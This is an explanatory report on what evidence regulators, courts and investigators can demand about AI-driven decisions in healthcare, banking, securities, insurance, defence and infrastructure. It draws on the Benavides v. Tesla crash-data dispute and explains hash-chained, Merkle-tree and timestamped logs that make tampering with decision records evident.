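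CMS can demand evidence from these companies without waiting for a complaint, because they accept its terms when they join the programme. They must report how many requests they approve and refuse, how long decisions take, how many requests doctors resubmit and how often a second review reverses a refusal. CMS may also audit decisions against Medicare's coverage rules. If a company falls short, CMS can require a corrective plan, withhold payment or remove it from the programme.

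This kind of audit can show that a refusal was wrong, but none of the listed measures would record which version of a model handled a request or what the software recommended before the clinician decided. If clinicians accepted 99 of every 100 recommendations to refuse, CMS could not learn that from the number of refusals.

An example from Ohio shows how the totals could mislead. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the missing parts were ready, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group (EFF 2026). A regulator who saw only the approval rate from such a period might think the company was being generous, when in fact its software was unfinished.

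WISeR's tracking numbers make omissions easier to find. Medicare's claims system assigns a number to every request, and the reviewing company must return its decision with that number, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). An unanswered request therefore appears as a number without a decision. The company cannot erase that record, because a separate contractor enters the request in Medicare's system. The protection is weaker when a doctor applies directly to the company. The company must then tell the contractor about the request, which has no number until it does.

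Independent evidence is more important because of how the companies are paid. Each earns a share of the money Medicare saves when a refusal stands, and loses the payment if the patient wins an appeal. CMS also adjusts payments for quality, but EFF found that low scores cut them by only 5 to 10 per cent. All else being equal, a company could make up a 10 per cent cut with about 11 per cent more refusals that stand.

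Members of the public can also seek the evidence through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records, even if they have not been harmed. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a federal court in California on 25 March, seeks records about WISeR that EFF had requested from CMS in January. The records include the companies' contracts, any tests of their software for accuracy, bias or invented statements, and any audits.

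CMS has released the records in stages. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 others on 27 October. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, though that figure cannot show how many of those treatments patients needed.

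The October release included warnings from CMS to four of the six companies, described in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). CMS told Virtix Health, the reviewer for Washington state, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. It told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.

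CMS was using its powers within weeks of the launch, mostly over delays, paperwork and an online portal that did not open. EFF's list of released documents mentions no tests of the software for accuracy or bias. CMS may not have released them yet, or may never have had any. The Act covers only records that an agency holds, so the public cannot use it to get test results that a regulator never requested from a supplier. Agencies may also withhold trade secrets.

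WISeR is still running. The Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up a resolution to end it, and the temporary spending law that keeps it going expires on 11 December 2026.

### Banks

From 2011, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 when they built and checked statistical models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which still describes validation in some detail. Reviewers assess whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, and compare its outputs with what later happened. The bank also monitors the model for deterioration, and its reviewers should have enough independence and influence to get the model changed.

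The new guidance is less strict than the old about what evidence banks should keep of this work. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, and for documentation that somebody unfamiliar with the model could follow. The new guidance lets each bank decide when to review its models, and presents documentation mainly as a help to the bank's own management. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

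It is also explicitly unenforceable: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act against a breach of the law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. They also keep their statutory power to inspect a bank's records and question its staff, and they do so on a regular schedule. A bank that hid a validation report would be obstructing an examination, but if it never wrote one, the examiner would have to show that the omission was unsafe or broke a law.

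The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their general risk management to decide what controls these systems need. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the same at a meeting on 1 May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The agencies also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

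It would be unclear whether the guidance covered a model like the example hospital's. A bank that used a language model to read loan applications and return only a risk score would be using generative technology to do the work of a traditional statistical model, and could plausibly argue that the guidance did not apply. Regulators have good reason not to write detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months, but the exclusion leaves supervisors without agreed standards for validating the systems whose workings are hardest to explain.

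Consumer-credit law fills part of the gap. Under the federal Regulation B, a lender must keep a consumer's application, and any recorded information used to assess it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. The lender must also give refused applicants its reasons. An examiner can therefore expect to find the inputs to a loan decision, whereas the example hospital had no comparable duty to keep the inputs to its scores.

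The Bank of England asks for more in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which has been in force since May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its definition of a model includes systems whose inputs or outputs are not numbers, so it can cover a language model. Banks should keep an inventory of their models, have independent staff validate them, assess themselves against the statement every year and make a named senior manager responsible. Documentation should let an independent expert understand a model and replicate its results.

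SS1/23 sets out expectations, and breaching it is not automatically an offence. But a bank that could not produce its self-assessment would have to explain why to the Bank of England, which can demand information from a firm or require an outside expert to report on it at the firm's expense.

### Securities trading

Securities rules are older and much more specific about records. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to keep records of orders, trades and business communications, mostly for three or six years. Rule 17a-4 governs how they store electronic records. For decades, brokers had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since 2023 they may instead use a system that keeps a complete audit trail of every change or deletion, including when it happened and who made it, so that an examiner can recreate the original record.

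SEC staff can ask for these records at any time, and the broker must supply them promptly in a usable electronic form. Penalties for missing records can be severe even without proof that the records concealed wrongdoing. In a campaign that began in 2021, the SEC fined firms more than $2 billion, mainly for failing to keep business messages that their employees had sent on private messaging apps.

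If the example hospital had to follow Rule 17a-4, an administrator could not quietly change the version label on the dead patient's entry. But the rule protects only the records that other rules require a broker to make. Those records include orders and trades, but not the weights of the model that chose a trade or the data it received.

European rules come closer to identifying the software. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, a national regulator can ask a firm, regularly or at any time, to describe its algorithmic trading strategies, the limits it sets on them and how it tested them. Firms must record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it. Every year they must assess and validate their systems and controls, and their senior managers must approve the resulting report. High-frequency traders must keep a time-ordered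 record of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years. Regulators can fine a firm up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover for breaches.

Firms also report their trades to the regulator, usually by the end of the next working day. If an algorithm made the investment decision, the report must include a code identifying that algorithm, and the firm must use the code consistently. Patients' risk scores carry no comparable code. Because the regulator receives the report soon after the trade, the firm cannot later change its account without contradicting the report.

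However, the code is only a label, and a firm can be wrong about what software it is running. In 2012 a technician at the American broker Knight Capital failed to copy new trading software to one of eight servers. Old software on that server sent out many unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A report naming the new software would have been false for trades from that server, even if nobody at the firm had lied.

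### Insurance companies

American states supervise insurers separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). State examiners already have broad access to an insurer's records, in scheduled examinations or when a particular concern arises, and in many states an insurer that refuses access can lose its licence. However, examiners have lacked a common set of questions about AI.

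Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' (NAIC) AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026), a law firm's alert to insurers, describes the tool's four parts, which cover how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind its models. States are using the questions to examine insurers' finances and treatment of customers, and in more general inquiries, according to NAIC working-group papers (2026).

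The NAIC's AI evaluation tool gives regulators a better way to question insurers but little new power. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025) reported that states do not have to use it. At a February meeting, the working group discussed wording to clarify that its questions about governance "are not intended to create new requirements", according to minutes published by NAIC (2026). An insurer that has never tested a model for errors could therefore truthfully answer that it has no results. The examiner would then have to find a breach of existing insurance law, such as the ban on unfairly discriminatory prices.

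Insurers in the pilot were scheduled to complete surveys until 30 September, and a revised tool was due for public comment that month, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). The most important issue in the commissioners' answers to those comments will be whether an insurer must create evidence or only hand over what it already has.

### Evidence that nobody yet requires

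The table below compares these demands with the six questions about the dead patient's score. Regulators most often ask for evidence of general performance and documents about what an organisation knew, and least often for evidence that connects one output to one model. None of these rules requires an operator to keep the exact input, model and settings together so that an examiner can rerun the case. They also don't require technical proof that the recorded model produced the recorded output, or a count of how often people depart from an AI system's recommendations.

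| Question | Medical devices (US) | Medicare's WISeR | Banks (US) | Securities trading (US and EU) | Insurers (US pilot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What went in and came out? | Medical records, but not the exact input | The request and the final decision | Information used to assess a consumer's loan application | Orders and trades, in protected storage in the US | Whatever files examiners request |
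| Which model ran? | The manufacturer's version history | Not among the listed measures | An inventory of models, as good practice | In the EU, the firm's code for the algorithm | Details of high-risk systems |
| Why this output? | No explanation of each output | Reasons for the decision, not the software's recommendation | Reasons for refusing a borrower | In the EU, a description of the strategy on request | Information about systems and data, not single decisions |
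| How well does it do over many cases? | Tests before sale; later monitoring in some cases | Audits, reversals and appeals | Validation against outcomes, as good practice | In the EU, a yearly self-assessment | Existing test results, if examiners ask |
| What did people do with the output? | Sometimes described in incident reports | A clinician reviews each refusal | No standard record | In the EU, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision | A description of human oversight |
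| What did the organisation know? | Complaints, internal audits and incident reports | Audit results and corrective plans | Validation reports, if the bank wrote them | In the EU, software changes and who approved them | Governance documents |

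## What can be required in defence and critical infrastructure

Civil regulators can order a bank or a device maker to open its files, though the files may contain little. Armed forces seldom face an outside inspector with that power. Regulators of companies that run power grids, pipelines and water systems ask mainly about cyberattacks and supply interruptions, and rarely about how an AI system behaved.

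Machines in both sectors can also act faster than people can follow. When the Spanish and Portuguese grid collapsed on 28 April 2025, the final cascade took less than half a minute. AI did not cause that blackout, but staff have almost no time to observe or decide anything during such an event, so investigators depend on what the equipment recorded.

Physical effects can destroy evidence or create it. A missile usually destroys its own computer on impact, but a bombed building or a blackout leaves traces that the operator does not control, such as debris, witnesses' videos and measurements on neighbouring grids.

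In an invented military counterpart to the hospital example, an army's software scores buildings by how likely they are to contain weapons. It gives a bakery a score of 0.80, an officer approves a strike, and 12 people die. The six questions about the dead patient's score also apply to the bakery's score, but the victims' families live abroad, the records are secret, and few courts will hear their claim.

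### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires more than 170 states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. Government lawyers normally carry out this review, using technical descriptions and test results. If they reviewed the software that chose the bakery, they would want to know how often it mistakes civilian buildings for military ones, and under what conditions. States disagree on whether software that only recommends targets needs such a review.

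The article does not require a state to publish or share its review, and it sets no minimum amount of testing. A review also covers a type of weapon, so it would contain nothing about the strike on the bakery.

The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in September 2026, records Ukraine's delegate saying that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while some members have none. Delegates also disagreed about when a change to a weapon should trigger a new review. Britain wanted to require one when the change has a "material" impact on how the weapon finds and attacks targets. The threshold matters for AI because engineers can retrain a model many times after the legal review, and each retraining may change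 its error rate.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department sets its own rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing against opponents who adapt. The tests must give enough confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or prompt its human operator for further instructions.

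Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. A modified weapon needs fresh approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the original approval. These decisions should leave a record of what the department knew and when.

Several kinds of weapon need no senior approval. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, and some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against attacks that leave little time to respond. The directive calls for officials to document why an exemption applies, so an internal auditor can at least check the reasoning. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need.

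The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers much of what armies now use AI for. In the bakery case an officer approved the target, so even if the software counted as part of a weapon, it would probably need no senior review. Stand-alone targeting software may fall outside the directive because the directive covers only weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring far more of the relevant software under review, but it would not show whether the officer gave the recommendation any real thought.

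The directive requires AI to be "traceable", which means that relevant personnel understand how it works and that its methods, data sources and design documents are open to audit. Only the department's own staff are entitled to this understanding. The provisions cover how engineers build and test a weapon, but do not list what the weapon must record about a particular attack.

The department's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. The office is independent of the programmes it tests, though not of the department. In May 2025 the defense secretary ordered its staff cut from more than 90 to 46, even though it has a growing number of AI systems to check.

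A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. 谭 (2026) reports in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the government had still not published a new version by late September. The 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Tan (2026) describes continuing disagreement about what "autonomous weapon" means in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so the scope of the approval rules could change along with their content.

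### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group's provisional draft, *Rolling text* (December 2025), covers weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Software that leaves the final choice to an officer, as in the bakery case, would fall outside that description.

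The draft contains provisions on legal reviews and testing, and states that people remain responsible for their decisions because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Under the draft, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the laws of war. Investigators would need records of what a weapon detected, which software it ran and who authorised its use, but the draft does not require anyone to keep them. Because the mechanisms are internal, the armed forces whose conduct is in question would also run the inquiry. Peru's delegate said in September 2026 that Peru could accept dropping the word "internal".

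By then, delegates were also debating whether a weapon's behaviour should be "traceable". Britain's delegate said the term generally means being able to "track and reconstruct the lifecycle, data lineage, and decision logic" behind an AI system's outputs, and proposed referring only to explainability because the two ideas are closely related. Mexico and Peru wanted to keep both. They had the better case as far as evidence is concerned, because investigators could be unable to reconstruct an attack if nobody saved its data, even if the commander understood in general how the weapon behaves.

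The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed, according to a *Washington Post* investigation that Xinhua summarised. The removed safeguards included requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably, and that a person review AI-chosen targets before an attack. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, also reports that the human review requirement was removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down".

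The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that agreement on a common set of elements, including measures on accountability, was a "monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate also welcomed the agreement, but complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

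Even that agreement gives outsiders little basis for demanding evidence. Another United Nations transcript shows that before the report was adopted, Turkey said it understood the report to create no new legal obligations, and that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Turkey spoke only for itself, but no other delegate spoke when the chair invited further comments.

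The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. Most governments wanted to negotiate a binding agreement. A few states, including the United States and Russia, blocked this under the consensus rule, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an "instrument". Members will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

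Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened overnight. At about 2:00 a.m., a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions" was still under discussion. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The experts could still propose a duty to keep records of attacks, but any member can block it.

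### Who can see classified evidence

Within the US government, commanders, military investigators, the Defense Department's inspector general and the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces can examine secret evidence about a weapon. A 2024 law also requires the department to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. None of these people represents the victims of a strike, and they usually cannot tell the victims what they have seen.

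An American court can order the government to produce a secret document, but the government may invoke the state secrets privilege to resist. The Supreme Court set out the modern privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after three civilians died in the crash of a military aircraft carrying secret equipment. Their widows asked for the accident report, and the Court upheld the government's refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, described missing heat shields in the engines and contained little about the secret equipment.

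*Reynolds* is an old case, and judges now sometimes read disputed documents in private, but it still shows why a government's description of a record is weak evidence of what the record contains. The British system gives claimants slightly more help. In a closed hearing, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see the secret evidence and challenge it for the claimant, but normally cannot discuss it with the claimant.

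The bakery families would probably lose in an American court before it considered the evidence. The law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims for injuries suffered abroad or arising from combat in wartime. In 2017 a federal appeals court also refused to hear a claim by relatives of two Yemeni men killed in a drone strike, because it considered the strike a political question. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the decision but wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke".

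Suing the software's supplier would be difficult too. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor can defeat a claim over a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Each of these points depends on documents held by the contractor and the government. A supplier may therefore be better protected if it has kept thorough records of its test failures and warnings.

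Victims therefore often have to rely on evidence that the army does not control. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first called the strike justified, but admitted a mistake within three weeks, after journalists used security-camera footage and interviews to trace the driver's movements that day. Outside evidence of this kind can show that the building was a bakery, but not what score the software gave it or how long the officer looked at it.

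### Power grids and other infrastructure

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other American agencies and their counterparts in six allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The agencies advise companies to find out where their suppliers' products contain AI, test it before connecting it to live equipment, and monitor it for declining accuracy. They also say that people should stay responsible for safety and be able to bypass the AI, and that companies should not rely on large language models for safety decisions.

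A company that followed this advice would have test reports and suppliers' disclosures to show an examiner. But the guidance is voluntary, so a regulator could not penalise a water company merely for having no such reports.

American electricity companies have binding duties to report incidents. North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standards require them to report a qualifying cyberattack within one hour of identifying it. They must also tell the Department of Energy within an hour about certain physical events, such as an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes. The second duty applies whatever the cause, so it could cover a failure that began with an AI system. Neither duty requires the company to save the model's input or version.

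A separate federal law will require companies in many infrastructure sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency's implementing rule takes effect. CISA's 2024 proposal would also require them to keep relevant logs and other technical evidence for two years. These rules would not normally cover a model's bad forecast if no attacker was involved.

A NERC standard for tracking software changes is the closest thing to an American rule on the AI component itself. Companies must keep an up-to-date list of the software installed on the more important systems that control the grid, including custom programs, and must authorise any changes to that software. At the most critical sites, they must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. NERC standards carry penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day.

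A grid company could use this list to show which AI program it had installed. The list might not show which weights the program was using, because the company could argue that weights are data, not software. The standard also covers only equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand might therefore fall outside the standard, even though staff use its forecast to decide which power stations to run.

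European reporting rules are broader, because the EU's main network security law, the NIS2 Directive, covers failures as well as attacks. Energy and other essential companies must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally file a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of that notice. If a faulty model disrupted the electricity supply, the company would have to investigate the failure, but the directive does not specify what evidence about the model it must produce.

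The AI Act will go further from 2 December 2027. Its high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in running electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Suppliers of such systems will have to keep technical documentation and logs, and report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. While investigating a serious incident, they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. An ordinary forecasting tool might not count as a safety component, in which case none of these requirements would apply to it.

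### Recorders in aircraft, cars and power grids

Some physical systems already carry recorders for use after an accident. Their designers chose what to record with conventional machinery in mind.

| Recorder | What it captures | Who holds the data | What is usually missing about an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder in large US airliners | At least 88 measurements, such as speed, altitude and control positions, over 25 hours | The airline, until accident investigators take custody | Full sensor inputs and model weights |
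| Crash recorder in US cars | Speed, braking, accelerator use and seat belts, usually for 5 seconds before impact | The car, whose owner or lessee owns the data by federal law | Camera images and what the software recognised in them |
| Automated-driving recorder under UN Regulation 157 | When the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or makes an emergency manoeuvre | The car | Camera images and the reasons for steering or braking |
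| Grid disturbance recorder under NERC standards | Voltage, current and the opening or closing of circuit breakers | The grid company, which must hand data over on request | Recommendations that staff received and the inputs behind them |

Regulation 157 applies to cars that can keep their lane on some roads without the driver's constant attention. Unusually, it requires that investigators be able to identify the software version present at each recorded event. This helps establish which model ran, if the version label is correct.

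Grid recorders have become more useful since the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, when investigators struggled to put events in order because companies' clocks disagreed. Companies must now synchronise their recorders closely. But they need to keep the data retrievable for only ten days, so the equipment may overwrite it before an investigator asks for it.

In conventional automation, measurements like these can often explain a decision. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in 2018, the flight recorder showed that two sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees and that the aircraft had repeatedly pushed the nose down automatically. Engineers knew how the software used the faulty sensor's readings, so they could work out why it had done this.

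A learned model has no comparably short rule that an investigator can look up. To repeat its calculation, the investigator would need its exact weights, all its sensor inputs and anything it carried over from earlier moments. Eight cameras that each take 36 images a second, at 1.2 million pixels per image, produce about 346 million pixels a second, so 30 seconds would fill about 10 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to save only short extracts, and they decide what the extracts contain.

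### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had looked away to pick up his phone. The victims' side settled with McGee and later sued Tesla.

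Immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" that included what its cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's server confirmed it had received the file, and moments later the car automatically "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking marks the file's space as available, but the contents remain until the computer overwrites them. This standard procedure left Tesla with the only copy that anyone could readily open.

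About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. The technician gave him some data and said it was corrupted. The technician later said he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

For years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the lawyers retrieved the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The victims' technical expert, a hacker who uses the name greentheonly, objected because starting it could have overwritten the deleted file. The two sides eventually agreed that he could work from a forensic copy, which reproduces everything in a computer's storage, including deleted files. He found the key data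 within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received the snapshot in 2019.

Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports advice from Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety and was not involved in the case. He said that a memory card inside a Tesla's main computer can hold more data than the car sends to the company, but in a proprietary format that is hard to extract. He advised owners to make sure nobody touches the computer after a serious crash and to document who has had custody of the card. Insurers can make this difficult by selling the wrecked car for parts.

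The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and had planned a path through the parked car. At a steady 62 miles an hour, it would have covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The victims' lawyers stressed that the car never warned McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, argued that the same recording showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. Neither argument explains why the software planned that path.

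Smith told jurors that Tesla would never have thought of hiding evidence so helpful to its defence. "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," he said. He later called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and blamed a "perfect storm" of errors. A Tesla software engineer had testified that someone at the company probably took action to delete the copy on its central database, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's later statement that it had the data on its servers all along. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she ordered the company to pay the victims' costs of recovering it.

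In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the main claims were that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. The victims could prove both without explaining how the neural network worked. How much the missing data influenced the jury is uncertain. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect, while Koopman put more weight on Autopilot's design and Tesla's marketing.

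Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened control over its crash data, and that he would not be able to extract the data from a car that crashed today. Better security protects owners' data from thieves, but it makes crash victims more dependent on the manufacturer's copy.

Tesla has appealed, and the appeal was still pending in July 2026. On 9 July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of American reporting. If the limit were based on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $170 million.

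## Keeping records that reveal alteration or omission

The victims in the Tesla case could show that the company had received the crash data because their expert found proof in the wrecked car's computer. An operator can create similar proof in advance by regularly giving an outsider a short string of characters computed from its records. This makes the log tamper-evident, because altered records will no longer match the string, but omissions are much harder to find.

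### Linking the records

Suppose the example hospital keeps a full decision record for every score. Its software saves each record as a file and computes the file's 32-byte SHA-256 hash. If a doctor looks at the score an hour later, the software leaves the first record unchanged and adds a second that refers to it.

The file format has to be exact. If one export had the score as 0.31 and another had it as 0.310, the hashes would differ even without tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this with an encoding that strictly specifies field order and number format.

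Storing each hash beside its record adds little protection, because anyone who alters the record can replace the hash as well. The software therefore links each hash to the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the hash of record i, and H joins its two inputs and hashes the result. Each link h(i) depends on every record up to that point. Say the dead patient's record is number 120,000 of the year's 200,000, and an administrator changes the score from 0.31 to 0.13 to make the case look less like a near miss. The record no longer matches link 120,000, and correcting that link would change all 80,000 links after it.

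The administrator can recompute all those links in less than a second, and the log will look consistent again. The chain can reveal the administrator's tampering only if somebody outside their control already holds a later link.

A chain with no other protection can miss tampering by even a careless attacker. Bindschaedler and colleagues altered or deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last event in the log, because no later link depended on that event. Their attacker did not recompute the later links, so nine out of ten is a best case for detection.

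### Proving one record among 200,000

A chain is also awkward to use in court. To check the patient's record against the year's final link, an examiner would need the hashes of the 80,000 later records, about 2.6 megabytes. A Merkle tree makes the proof far smaller. The software joins the record hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns 200,000 hashes into 100,000. It repeats this until one hash, called the root, is left, which takes 18 rounds. If a round has an odd number of hashes, the software can pair the last one with itself.

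To prove that the patient's record is in the tree, the hospital supplies the record, its position, and one neighbouring hash for each round of the calculation. The 18 hashes, at 32 bytes each, take up 576 bytes. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which matches the expected 14 hashes.

An examiner would check the record as follows:

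1. Obtain the root from the outside party that holds it, not from the hospital.
2. Hash the record that the hospital has handed over.
3. Join the result to the first neighbouring hash, in the order that the record's position determines, and hash the pair. Do the same with the other 17.
4. Compare the final value with the root.

The two values match if the record still contains the original score of 0.31. If the score has been changed to 0.13, step 2 gives a different hash, which changes the result of every later step, so the final value does not match. The hospital cannot make the altered record match by supplying different neighbours, because nobody knows a practical way to find inputs that produce a chosen SHA-256 hash.

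A mismatch does not show who changed the record or what it originally said. Nobody can turn a hash back into the record it came from, so if the hospital has only the altered copy, the original score is lost. The hospital needs a second copy even if nobody tampers with its records, because a damaged disk produces the same mismatch as deliberate alteration.

The neighbouring hashes reveal almost nothing about other patients, as long as the hashed records are hard to guess. A score from 0.00 to 1.00 has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matched. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

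### Signing, timestamping and depositing the root

The hospital signs the root with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature ties the root to the hospital, but the hospital could still have given it a false date. To get a trusted timestamp, the hospital sends the root, but no patient records, to a timestamping authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns them.

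Under European law, if a "qualified" provider issued one of these timestamps, courts presume that the time is accurate and that the stamped data have not changed. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) plans to use qualified timestamps for logs of what AI agents do.

With a timestamp alone, the hospital could build two trees, one complete and one without its 40 worst cases, have both stamped on the same day, and decide later which to produce. To prevent this, it must deposit a single root for each period in a place others can see. The deposited root is a commitment, a hash that binds the hospital to its records without revealing them. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, checking the log alone could not expose a second version of history, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the log with deposited roots exposed all ten attempts.

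The table below adds a regulator to the places for deposit that they compare.

| Where the root goes | What an outsider has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator | The regulator's own filing | The regulator must agree to receive the roots |
| A timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | It may stamp two conflicting roots |
| A transparency log, a public list to which people can only add | The log's keeper, or independent witnesses who also sign its roots | Both sides must accept the same log |
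| A public blockchain | That the network keeps running and its history stays fixed | Outsiders must establish separately which account belongs to the hospital |

Based on 100 deposits on a test blockchain, Bindschaedler and colleagues project that depositing a root would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum and a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one root a day, the example hospital would pay about $2,500 a year on Ethereum or 84 cents on the cheaper network. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the two sides have not agreed in advance on a neutral party. A hospital or bank already has a regulator, so it would seldom need a blockchain.

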